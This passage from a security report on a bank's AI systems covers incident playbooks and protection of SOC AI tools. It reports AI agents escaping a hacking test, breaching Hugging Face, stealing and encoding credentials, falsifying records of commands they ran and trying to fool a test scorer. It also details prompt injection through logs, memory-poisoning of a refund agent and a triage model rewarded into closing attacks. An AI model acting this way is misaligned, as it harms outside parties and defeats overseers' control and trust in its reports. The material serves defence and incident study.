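Retraining should start from scratch or from parameters saved before the attack. Continuing from the poisoned model may leave some of the damage in place. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened a backdoor only slowly. The bank also needs to remove the bad examples before retraining, or it will train the same fault into the model again.

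The bank should withdraw a model or agent when it has no version it trusts, or can't limit the harm while it looks for one. The fraud model's "safe mode" replacement would then take over, and staff would answer the agent's mail. The bank can't retrain the agent's language model, which it rents, but it can switch to another version or supplier. Its contract should therefore name someone at the supplier who answers the phone at night.

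### Three playbooks for the bank

| | Poisoned training data | An agent misled by an email | Stolen fraud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign | Scores fall at one shop | The refund rule holds a payment | An unfamiliar account copies the model file |
| Contain | Stop nightly training and send that shop's late payments to staff | Switch off the refund tool and revoke the agent's keys to it | Revoke the account's access and block the destination |
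| Keep | The training data, the affected models and their provenance records | The full prompt, retrieved passages, answer and tool calls | Access logs and a list of everything else the account opened |
| Remove | The thief's payments, and those from linked cards | The email, and any copy in the retrieval store or the agent's memory | The thief's way into the model store |
| Recover | Retrain, compare with older models and pass every release gate | Make the tool refuse payments to other accounts, then test with reworded emails | Release a model that differs from the stolen one |

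In the poisoning case, the bank can check its repair by scoring late-night payments at the shop again after it has removed the thief's purchases and retrained the model. The score should return to about 0.90. If it stays near 0.79, investigators have probably missed some of his cards.

One held refund may be part of a larger attack on the agent. The shop could have printed the same hidden text on thousands of receipts, and some customers may have forwarded theirs before the bank had a rule. The SOC should search the stored prompts for the text and variations of it, then check every refund to the same account. Staff should also ask the receiving bank to freeze the money.

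A stolen model is harder to deal with because the bank can't get the copy back. The thief can test evasions on it in private, so query limits and alerts no longer help. Retraining on the same features may not help much either, since an evasion that works on one model often works on another with similar training. The bank could add a feature that the stolen model lacked and have staff check a random sample of payments that score just below the threshold.

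The red team can measure the remaining damage by attacking the bank's own copy of the stolen model and trying the successful evasions on the replacement. If 60 of 100 evasions still work on a model retrained in the usual way, but only 15 work on one with new features, the new features are worth the extra work. Lawyers should also consider whether the theft exposes customers, because the thief can now run membership inference as often as they like.

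CoSAI's framework is broadly consistent with the first two playbooks. CoSAI advises responders to disable an agent's tools, quarantine suspect sources and remove poisoned data. Its library has six sample playbooks, including ones for poisoned training data, prompt injection and poisoned retrieval stores. None covers stolen weights, although CoSAI lists model theft as an incident type and suggests that organisations write a playbook for it.

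CoSAI also recommends a quarterly discussion exercise and practice at restoring systems. The bank should time a rollback, since the release order, the old model's software or the person with the signing key may be missing during an incident.

### Who noticed the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, responders at OpenAI and Hugging Face worked on the same incident for days without knowing it. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with a benchmark called ExploitGym when its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Incident Technical Report*, published that August, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describe most of the defenders' response.

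| Date | What the defenders saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert at OpenAI about scanning inside its research network | Traced it to the hacking test and let the test continue |
| 5 July | Signs that agents had taken administrator rights on an internal package server | Took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials, then resumed tests on 7 July |
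| 11–13 July | Signals of an intrusion at Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off the intruder's access on 13 July |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure, which did not identify the intruder | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data |
| 19 July | A new alert at OpenAI about unusual activity by internal accounts | Began stopping the test five and a half hours later |
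| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies found the link |

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights how OpenAI learned what had happened. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials, and Hugging Face said it had already replaced some of them because an intruder had used them.

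OpenAI had warnings well before then. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet against the rules. The alert on 27 June worked as intended, and responders correctly identified its source but decided that the test could continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

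This is a fair criticism, though the decision in June was harder than it looks now. Hacking tests are supposed to produce scans, and responders see many meaningless alerts from them. The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI had dealt with a server flaw and blocked the paths the agents had used, but it had not examined the agents' behaviour. Its incident response leaders did not yet understand that agents had been sharing techniques. The bank could avoid the June mistake by deciding in advance that any action outside a test's written limits stops the test, whether a person or an agent took it.

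Hugging Face credits language models that sort its security alerts with connecting the signals and exposing the intrusion. According to its fuller timeline of 27 July, recounted in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), several tools, including the SIEM, raised alerts during the attack, but nobody gave the alerts higher priority or connected them while it was under way. The two accounts can both be true if the connection came late. Much of the intrusion happened over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

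### What the logs could show

Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the intruder took from 9 to 13 July. It used language models to rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys, and says this took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models it tried first refused the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator submitting attack commands from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in house. The bank should choose and test such a model before an incident.

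The agents had encoded the data they sent out, and noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets. Investigators found the rest after they reproduced the encoding. A company that replaced only the passwords from the first search would have left the intruder with the other three-quarters. When the bank can't be sure what an intruder read, it should replace every credential the intruder could have reached.

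Hugging Face's logs were less informative about the agents' motive. The company inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions, in a passage quoted by Schneier (2026) in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), who had access to the agents' written reasoning, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

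Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They estimate that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

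The records also contained false entries. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, agents had made it look as though they had run a different command. The cases the investigators found were small and easy to spot. They saw no agent succeed in deleting messages from the board, but agents had gained administrator rights on the board's servers by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July, so Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out tampering. Regularly copying a hash of the log to a separate system, as the bank does, would have helped settle the question.

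The investigators read only a small part of this material. They spent roughly $400,000 on computing for language models to search it, and they warn that the models made errors that took a while to catch and probably others that nobody has caught. Such errors matter most for the descriptions of what agents were thinking. The broad sequence of events is more reliable because OpenAI and Hugging Face reconstructed it from separate records. The investigators' remit did not cover how well OpenAI handled the incident, so the account of its missed warnings comes from OpenAI's own report.

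### Containment, and what the companies changed

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's systems. That day, agents in one test run regained administrator rights using key material that earlier agents had left in a shared cache. Responders who remove an intruder's accounts should therefore also search for what the intruder left behind.

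In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories they had used for messages. It then began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work with the research models most involved and locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running with little traffic. An inventory of every copy and descendant of a model would make a withdrawal like this faster and more certain.

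Hugging Face closed the flaws in its data processing, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. The agents had been able to change its source code, so it also had to check whether they had. According to noze, its review found no unauthorised changes, and its published software matched the expected hashes. Those hashes made it much easier for Hugging Face to reassure the people who download its software.

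OpenAI is now developing rules on what model behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause a test or approve a restart. It is also building tools that stop every test of a given type at once. When its monitors flag a serious problem, staff now have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the alert at 12:03 on 19 July, it would have paused the test about two hours before the agents read the secrets.

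OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may be true, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and it has not said how many false alarms the system raises. To be useful, an earlier alert would also have needed a better response than the one on 27 June.

### Telling the people affected

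OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents nine days after they first got into Hugging Face's production systems. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later.

Better detection could have shortened that delay. Once an organisation suspects that it has harmed someone else, how quickly it notifies them depends on who decides, so the bank's playbook should name the person who notifies outsiders, and a deputy. The time allowed for notification should start when the SOC has good reason to suspect that someone else's data or systems are involved, because waiting until investigators understand everything could take weeks. In its first message, the bank can say what it knows and when it will write again. On 16 July, Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens while it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. Legal deadlines also differ by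 country and industry, so before an incident happens, lawyers should list the ones that apply.

### Sharing incidents with other defenders

The Hugging Face case shows how much responders can learn from a second organisation's evidence. During its investigation, Hugging Face found the name of an OpenAI server and the outside account in which the agents stored files. If the companies had compared such details on 17 July, when OpenAI first made contact, they might have found the link before the agents did further damage on 19 July.

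CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook (2025) explains how companies can voluntarily report AI incidents and weaknesses to the agency and its partners. MITRE runs an incident-sharing scheme that sends anonymised reports to its participants, and CoSAI recommends submitting new attack techniques to ATLAS.

Several things discourage companies from using them. A useful report may contain customers' messages, working passwords or an attack that others could copy, and admitting to an incident can bring lawsuits and bad publicity. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might deter AI companies from inviting outside investigators again. They say this influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, and limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty.

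A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* found those terms far too restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents, and a law to compel companies to cooperate if necessary. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious, or at least review the work. A voluntary investigation can start sooner and may get more cooperation from staff, but the company under investigation decides whether it happens and what it covers.

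The bank can avoid some of these difficulties by sharing less. After the refund attack, other banks need to know that the instruction was in white text on a receipt, which account received the money and which ATLAS techniques the attacker used, but they don't need the customer's email.

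## How are the AI tools that the security team itself uses protected?

After the July intrusion, Hugging Face said that language models had sorted its alerts and rebuilt the timeline. The bank's eight analysts could benefit from similar help. But a tool that reads the SOC's alerts is also a target, because an attacker who misleads the tool may get an alert closed before anyone sees it.

### What security teams hand to AI

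Hubbard writes in *The Augmented Analyst* that AI is changing every stage of a SOC's work, from collecting data to responding to attacks. A model might draft a detection rule, judge whether an alert is harmless, gather evidence or isolate a machine. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey, 43% of respondents used AI tools outside any defined workflow.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations. Most valued language models for repetitive work such as writing reports and summarising threat news, but a majority rejected them for detection and incident analysis.

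The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied gave its more experienced analysts an AI companion that did the routine lookups and drafted a report. The analyst then decided how to close the ticket. The researchers estimate that the companion saved its heaviest users 30 to 50% of their time, but they relied on analysts' own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

Suppliers describe tools with more freedom to act. Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos told PCQuest that autonomous functions review and close more than half the cases in the company's monitoring service. Some protective steps, such as stopping a user from opening new sessions, can begin before the investigation ends. Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, which promotes the supplier Exaforce, describes customers who let AI act within limits once it has a good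 record.

Users are less enthusiastic in surveys. In a survey of about 200 SOCs reported by Cybersensus, 10% said AI had delivered excellent value and 19% said good value. Swimlane's *Why is AI Still Hard to Trust, Measure, and Govern?*, a supplier's summary of a separate SANS survey, reports that 63% of respondents had found shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats.

### Why these tools are exposed

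A SOC tool has to read text that attackers write. Even without an account, someone who tries to log in to the bank chooses the username that appears in the record of failed logins, and a visitor to its website can choose the name that their browser reports. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) recommends that designers assume attackers write part of the telemetry.

The tool also needs wide access. To investigate one alert, it may search the SIEM, the mail system and the device inventory. If it can respond to attacks, it can also disconnect computers from the network or lock accounts. An attacker who controlled it could learn what the SOC had noticed, hide an intrusion or shut down a healthy server.

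### Instructions and cover stories in the logs

In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) measured how well indirect prompt injection works through logs. They gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, 200 synthetic log entries for each of three tasks: labelling the entry, summarising it and recommending a response. In each set, 120 entries recorded attacks, and they added hostile text to a field that an attacker could fill in.

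Direct orders to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked. Text that falsely claimed to speak for the SOC's own staff worked more often, as did text that imitated the log's structure and seemed to end the entry with a verdict of harmless. The table gives the share of attacks that the planted text hid or played down.

| Task | Planted text | No defence | Fields marked as untrusted | Fields marked and answers restricted |
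|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | False authority | 68% | 15% | 33% |
| Label | Imitated structure | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| Summary | False authority | 49% | 44% | 24% |
| Summary | Imitated structure | 96% | 75% | 38% |
| Response | False authority | 34% | 11% | 20% |
| Response | Imitated structure | 39% | 37% | 10% |

Adding a defence sometimes made things worse. Restricting the model to a few fixed answers more than doubled the success rate of attacks that claimed false authority when the model was labelling. Summaries were the easiest to corrupt. In them, the model usually left the attack out instead of calling it harmless, so a check for the word "benign" would have missed nearly all of those failures. The study used one older model and no real logs, so the rates do not apply to a current product.

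*LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) tested eight models as agents that investigate faults in cloud systems and can run commands. Shah planted commands in 32 records, showed each record to each model five times and intercepted whatever the models tried to run. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 never tried to run the planted command, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B tried in 86% of trials. When Shah told the models to report problems without fixing them, the rate was below 2% for every model except Llama, which still tried to run the command 30% of the time.

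Noticing an attack was not enough to make a model safe. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed the planted text in 115 of 160 trials, but in 31 trials it tried other commands that Shah's software classed as dangerous. Microsoft's guardrail caught one record and Google's caught none. Both recognised the same text without the log around it, so the log format probably disguised it. An attack's success also depends on its type and the setting. OpenAI's GPT-4o tried Shah's planted commands in about half of its trials, but *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a study in which a different kind of planted telemetry succeeded 90% of the time on average against IT-operations agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

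An attacker may be able to mislead these tools without giving them instructions. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large company's logs and had language models sort the alerts. Planting fixed instructions rarely worked, but planting plausible excuses did, such as a note that a malicious program was an approved emergency repair. One of Google's cheaper models closed 19 of 46 attack cases without any planted text. When an attacker saw each verdict and tried again, the model closed 56% of the rest within eight attempts. The stronger Gemini 4 closed four of 28 cases without planted text and 17% of the rest under attack.

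A real attacker would rarely see the verdict, though they might notice that nobody had reacted. Marking text as untrusted does little against a cover story, because the model can't investigate the text without considering its claims.

### Detectors that learn the wrong lesson

SOCs used machine learning to spot malicious files and unusual traffic long before they had language models. In July 2019, two researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to bypass Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product that used a neural network to judge programs. They added text from a popular video game's program to the end of malicious files. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes their finding that the method worked on all of the top ten malware for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

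According to SC Media, Cylance had put some of the game's files on a list of safe programs, perhaps to prevent false alarms, and this biased the model towards anything that resembled them. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal. It said the technique got past one of several anti-malware components in certain circumstances, and it released a fix. CERT/CC's official warning, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), nevertheless says that simple changes got most known malicious files past the product.

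Canale found a similar shortcut in a more recent kind of classifier. It classified programs built with familiar tools almost perfectly, but flagged 30% of harmless programs built with a set it had not seen. The model had partly learned to recognise how developers build software instead of what malware does.

Attackers can also influence a detector's training. Many network detectors learn from records of connections, and anyone who can reach the network can create some. In *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors by poisoning as little as 0.001% of the training data, or 100 records in every 10 million. The detectors still worked almost normally on clean data. An outsider would first have to get suitable records into the training set.

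Some detectors keep learning after release and store old examples for retraining. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) points out that one corrupted stored example can affect every later update. The bank should therefore put its detectors through the same data checks and release gates as its fraud model.

Developers can also teach a triage model to miss attacks by accident. Canale trained a small model with a reward of 1 point for closing a false alarm and −1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert to a person earned 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was not. If the chance of an attack is *p*, the average rewards are

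closing: (1 − *p*) − *p* = 1 − 2*p*

sending to a person: 0.5*p*

Closing an alert therefore gives the model a higher expected reward whenever *p* is below 0.4, even if the alert has a 39% chance of being an attack. After this training, the model wrongly closed 43 to 86% of alerts about unfamiliar kinds of attack, compared with 36% before. Canale suspects that the reward caused this but cannot prove it. Making the penalty for closing an attack five times larger gave mixed results.

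### Analysts who accept a wrong verdict

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes two kinds of mistake that people make when they rely on automated advice. They commit errors of commission when they follow bad advice, and errors of omission when they overlook a problem because the tool did not flag it. Errors of omission are especially dangerous in a SOC, because an alert that the tool has closed may never reach an analyst. Thurner and colleagues' interviewees worried less about false alarms and more about missed attacks as they handed more work to AI. The SANS Institute says the biggest AI risk in a SOC is an analyst who trusts a bad tool.

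In Canale's simulation, models with no limits on which alerts they could close removed about 90% of false alarms, but they also left 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the system had detected with no alert. Analysts would have seen a short, accurate queue and had little reason to suspect a problem.

Other fields have good evidence of over-reliance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it in aviation and medical diagnosis, and says how strong it is depends on the task, the interface and who is accountable. There is less evidence from SOCs. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) finds few studies of how a tool's confidence signals affect analysts' decisions to escalate an alert.

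Somewhat reassuringly, Banstola and colleagues found that, on 108 tickets, analysts reused at least part of the companion's text 91% of the time but accepted its verdict only 67% of the time. However, in all seven outright disagreements, the companion called an event malicious and the analyst called it harmless. Nobody independently checked any of the verdicts. The study shows that analysts will overrule what they judge to be a false alarm, but it gives little evidence of whether they would catch an attack that the companion had called harmless.

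Making evidence easy to check can help. Analysts used the companion on only three tickets in its first four weeks, when it gave its findings as text. They used it on the other 105 after it began attaching screenshots of the pages it had consulted. The tool software took these screenshots, so the language model could not invent them. A screenshot shows what a page contained, but the companion may still have looked in the wrong places.

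*Trusting the Tool* also cites research in which people relied less on AI when they had to decide before seeing its advice. The bank's analysts could decide first on one alert in 20, since doing so for every alert would mean the tool saved them little time. This would also show how often they change their minds to agree with the tool.

### One triage agent at the bank

If the bank gives an agent the alerts that its tier 1 analysts now sort, the agent should start with read-only access. Banstola and colleagues' companion can call only a fixed set of read-only functions, so a failed run wastes an investigation but changes nothing. It also runs its models on the university's own computers, so names and internal addresses stay in house.

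An agent with read-only access can still leak data. A planted instruction might make it include a customer's details in a web search. The bank should therefore restrict outside lookups to addresses, domain names and file hashes copied from the alert.

The bank's software should separate facts that its own systems generate, such as the time and the device, from text that outsiders supply. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* advises limiting the length of outside text and marking it clearly before a model reads it. Pandey and Bhujang want the model to cite the fields behind any verdict of "harmless". The bank could also reject a verdict based only on outside text. If a log entry contains a claim that a program is an approved repair, the agent should check the bank's own records for the approval.

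Fixed rules should also decide which alerts the agent may close. In Canale's best design, alerts above a set level of risk go straight to analysts. The model can close the others only if it reports at least 90% confidence. Across three simulations, the system detected 127 of 209 attacks, and 102 of those reached analysts whatever the model decided. With Gemini 4 as the model, the other 25 also reached analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

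In three new simulations, however, it hid four attacks. The confidence rule also depends on accurate confidence estimates, but all the small models that Canale fine-tuned reported 90% confidence for every answer, and one of them hid 15 of the 25 attacks. The simulations had unusually complete logs, and the system detected only 17% of the types of attack its rules had not been tuned for. The bank should treat the design as promising and test it on its own alerts.

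The software that runs the agent's tools should log what the agent read, each lookup it made and the verdict it reached. The agent should not be able to change this log. An agent's own account of its work is not enough, because some agents in the Hugging Face case disguised the commands they had run.

Seeded test alerts can show whether these measures work. The benchmark in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) is a model for such tests, as it replays recorded attacks and hides the correct answers from the agent. The bank could mix two recorded attacks a day into the queue. If the agent passed all 60 in a month to an analyst, the bank could be 95% confident that the agent wrongly closes no more than about 5% of similar attacks. Some tests should contain cover stories, and some should use attacks the SOC has no rule for.

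The bank can also test its analysts by attaching a wrong verdict to a few of the seeded alerts. The shift leader needs a list of the tests so that nobody shuts down a real server because of one. Bugal recommends reviewing an autonomous system's decisions closely for the first 90 to 180 days. The seeded tests should continue after that, because the model, the logs and the attacks will change.

### When is approval worth the wait?

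If the agent is later allowed to respond to incidents, it should propose actions for separate software to check. *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) describes a system that allows only commands on an approved list. *SOCpilot* (2026) checks a model's whole response plan against the SOC's policy before an analyst approves it. In a test on 200 real incidents from the financial sector, two commercial models given the same prompt and evidence broke the rules at different rates. The bank therefore cannot rely on a well-written prompt to enforce its policy.

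Human approval prevents some wrong actions but gives real attackers more time. Let *q* be the chance that the agent is right to act, *h* the harm an attacker does per minute and *t* the minutes that approval takes. Let *w* be the harm of a wrong action and *c* the share of wrong proposals that the analyst catches. Approval is worth the delay if

(1 − *q*) · *c* · *w* > *q* · *h* · *t*

Suppose the agent is right 80% of the time, and an analyst takes 15 minutes to review each proposal and catches 90% of mistakes. Wrongly isolating a laptop costs £200 in lost work, while an attacker on it does £100 of harm a minute. Approval would prevent £36 of harm per proposal on average but cost £1,200 in delay, so the agent should act at once. Wrongly shutting down a payment server might cost £200,000, while an attacker on it might do £1,000 of harm a minute. Approval then prevents £36,000 of harm on average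 and costs £12,000 in delay, so the agent should wait for approval.

The second result depends on a careful analyst. One who approved almost everything and caught only 20% of mistakes would prevent an average of £8,000 of harm per proposal, less than the cost of the delay. The bank should then improve the review or take the action away from the agent, rather than drop the review, because wrong shutdowns would then cost an average of £40,000 per proposal.

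Shah suggests allowing agents to read freely, requiring approval for changes and blocking the most dangerous commands. The bank could adapt that scheme to how easily it can undo each action:

| Action | Can the bank undo it? | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate a laptop or block new logins | Yes, within minutes | The agent acts, and an analyst reviews it within 30 minutes |
| Isolate a payment server | Yes, but not the lost payments | One analyst approves |
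| Wipe a machine or delete mail | Perhaps not | Two people approve, after someone copies the evidence |
| Close an alert | Yes, if someone knows to reopen it | The agent closes low-risk alerts only, and analysts check a random sample |

The bank should also cap automatic actions, for example at three laptops an hour. Otherwise an attacker could make the agent shut down the office by planting signs of infection on hundreds of machines. At night, the agent needs a second person to call if the first does not answer, because a slow approval could give an intruder hours to work, as OpenAI's delay on 19 July did for its agents.

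## How do the three parts work as one programme?

The bank has people who look after its data, engineers who release its models, testers who attack them and analysts who watch them. If these groups work separately, a weakness that the testers find may never reach the engineer who could fix it or the analyst who could spot a thief using it.

Each group leaves a gap when it works alone. Data security can record that an email came from outside, but that record doesn't stop the agent from following the email's instructions. A hostile email can mislead a new version of the agent hours after MLSecOps approves it. A red team's report changes nothing until somebody acts on it, and the SOC's alert may arrive after the money has gone.

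### One inventory, one vocabulary, one queue

RAND's catalogue of controls includes a central inventory of the models in use, mainly to prevent theft and supply-chain attacks. The bank's inventory should also cover datasets and agents. The entry for the support agent would list the supplier's model and version, the agent's instructions, its retrieval store, its tools and their limits, and where its logs go. It would also name an owner and a deputy whom the SOC can phone at night.

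Without a shared inventory, the data team might call a dataset "payments_v3" while it is listed in the model registry as "fraud training set". An analyst who gets an alert about the dataset may then not know which model was trained on it.

The groups also need to use the same names for attacks. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends using ATLAS for the steps of an exercise that involve a model and ATT&CK for the ordinary intrusion steps around them. If the bank labels its findings, rules and playbooks with these techniques, an analyst can look up a technique and find all the entries related to it.

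These labels need upkeep. Microsoft's *Artificial Intelligence Security*, a set of controls for AI systems, gives two ATLAS numbers for prompt injection on the same page. In January 2026, Microsoft used AML.T0020 for a compromised model supply chain, but by May the same number meant poisoned training data. The bank should store each technique's name with its number and check both against ATLAS itself.

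ATLAS provides labels for attacks but prescribes no controls against them, as the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) notes. SAFE-AI, a companion report, helps to fill this gap by linking ATLAS threats to controls in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue, according to *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026).

Finally, red-team findings, failed release checks, suspicious data and lessons from incidents should go into one queue. Someone then has to decide, for example, whether a suspect software library is more urgent than a refund the agent should not have paid. Microsoft's published severity classes for AI vulnerabilities could be a starting point, but the bank should rank findings mainly by what it could lose.

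Some findings have no acceptable fix. Kalin, Noever and Ciolino (2021) advise in *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development* that if protecting a model would make it miss its performance targets, the team should carry the attack forward as a risk for a review board. At the bank, a finding could leave the queue only after it passes a retest or a named manager accepts the risk until a set date.

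### One finding from start to finish

The bank's refund rule holds a payment if the agent has read outside mail in the same conversation and the money would go to a different account. The red team tries to bypass this rule using a test copy of the agent and a dummy ledger.

After each case, the agent saves a short note for later. The testers plant an email about a £480 purchase, with an instruction to record a new account for the customer's refunds in the note. A tester playing a member of staff then starts a new conversation and asks the agent to pay the refund. The agent reads its note and sends £480 to the testers' account. The new conversation contains no outside mail, so the rule does not raise an alert. The attack works in three of 20 attempts.

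| Day | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Red team | Reports the attack, with its exact text and times |
| 1 | SOC | Searches stored conversations for real cases, and has staff approve any refund to a new account |
| 3 | Data security | Marks outside mail as untrusted, along with any note or copy made from it |
| 5 | MLSecOps | Limits the refund tool to the account or card that paid, and adds a release test |
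| 6 | SOC | Changes the rule and writes a playbook |
| 8 | Red team | Retests with changed attacks |

Ordinary software applies the untrusted mark, because text in an email could cause the language model to leave it off. Most cases begin with a customer's email, so most notes will carry the mark. The mark is therefore too common to justify an alert by itself.

Because of the new limit on the refund tool, staff must now handle the dozen or so refunds a day that go to a new account. At five minutes each, this takes about an hour a day.

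The release test runs whenever the agent's model, instructions or tools change. It first calls the refund tool directly to pay a wrong account, and that payment must fail every time. It then replays the planted email 20 times and counts how often the agent tries to pay. If the count rose from three to ten, the bank would know that the new version was easier to mislead, even though no money had moved.

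The SOC's new rule follows the mark instead of the conversation:

```
WHEN the agent asks the refund tool to pay out
IF   anything in the agent's prompt is marked untrusted
AND  the money would go to an account or card
     other than the one that paid
THEN log the tool's refusal and alert the SOC
```

An alert now means the tool has blocked an attempt. Under the playbook, the analyst traces the note to the original email, copies both as evidence, and finds any other notes from the same email.

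For the retest, the testers try 40 variations of the attack, including rewordings, other languages, instructions in attachments, and notes that the agent copies into other notes. No money reaches the wrong account. But in four cases the agent attempts the payment and the SOC gets no alert, because the software that shortens old notes drops the untrusted mark. The data security team fixes the software, the testers repeat those four attacks along with some new ones, and the finding closes on day 11.

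### Purple teaming an AI system

The bank could have found the missing mark sooner by putting the testers and defenders in the same room. Kalin and colleagues propose, but did not test, a scheme in which a purple team uses the results of attacks to work out how to protect the model and its data. An orange team teaches developers about attacks, and a green team builds the lessons into new models. They suggest that one person could do the orange team's work in a small organisation. For a bank with eight analysts, getting these jobs done matters more than having a separate team for each.

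In a purple-team session at the bank, a tester sends an attack while a detection engineer watches the SIEM and a machine learning engineer watches the agent. They check whether the attack worked, whether the right records arrived and whether the rule raised an alert. If there was no alert, they can look for the cause together straight away.

The red team needs to repeat each attack, since an agent's responses vary. Suppose it sends the planted email 20 times, the agent attempts the payment three times and the rule catches two. The rule's catch rate is two out of three, because it had nothing to catch in the other 17 runs. Three attempts are too few to judge the rule, but the engineer can test it further by sending the tool 50 suspicious payment requests directly, with the untrusted mark attached. Running the rule on a week of ordinary refunds would show how many false alerts to expect.

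The exercise for the fraud model takes longer. The testers add fake payments to a copy of the training data, let the nightly process train a model on that copy, and check the next morning whether the release gates detected the tampering.

Everyone in a purple-team session knows an attack is coming, so the session tests the rules better than it tests the people. An occasional unannounced test at night would show whether the analyst on duty finds and uses the playbook.

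### Measuring the programme

Kalin and colleagues suggest tracking computing and staff time, which show what the work costs but not whether it protects anything. Counting findings can also mislead, because the number falls if the system gets safer or if the testers stop trying. The bank could use these measures instead:

| Measure | How the bank calculates it | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
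| Time from finding to tested rule | Median days until a replayed attack raises an alert | A hasty rule may flood the SOC with false alerts |
| Techniques with a tested detection | Relevant ATLAS techniques whose rule passed a test in the last 90 days, divided by all the relevant ones | One rule may catch only one form of a technique |
| Fixes that survive a retest | Fixes that withstand changed attacks, divided by all the fixes retested | Easy retests make the share look better |

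In the refund case, the SOC changed its rule on day 6, but the rule did not work reliably until day 11. The bank should count the full ten days.

For the second measure, suppose the bank decides that 40 techniques could affect its two systems. It has rules for 18 of them and has tested the rules for ten in the last 90 days, so the share is 25%. Including the untested rules would make it 45%. Those rules may work, but a renamed log field could have disabled any of them.

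If nine of 12 fixes survive a retest, the share is 75%, but with so few fixes the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 95%. A rise from nine to ten next quarter would therefore be very weak evidence of improvement, and the bank would learn more from finding out why the other three fixes failed.

### How much do extra layers help?

Suppose an attack has to get past a guardrail, the agent's own training and a check on the agent's answer, and each of these misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the share that gets past all three is

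0.10 × 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.001

or one attack in 1,000. Independence means that an attack which fools one control is no more likely than any other to fool the next. That is doubtful here, because all three may be language models reading the same text.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks defeat all three controls. Each control still misses 10% overall, so it misses about 5.3% of the remaining attacks. Even if those other failures are independent, the share that gets through is

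0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

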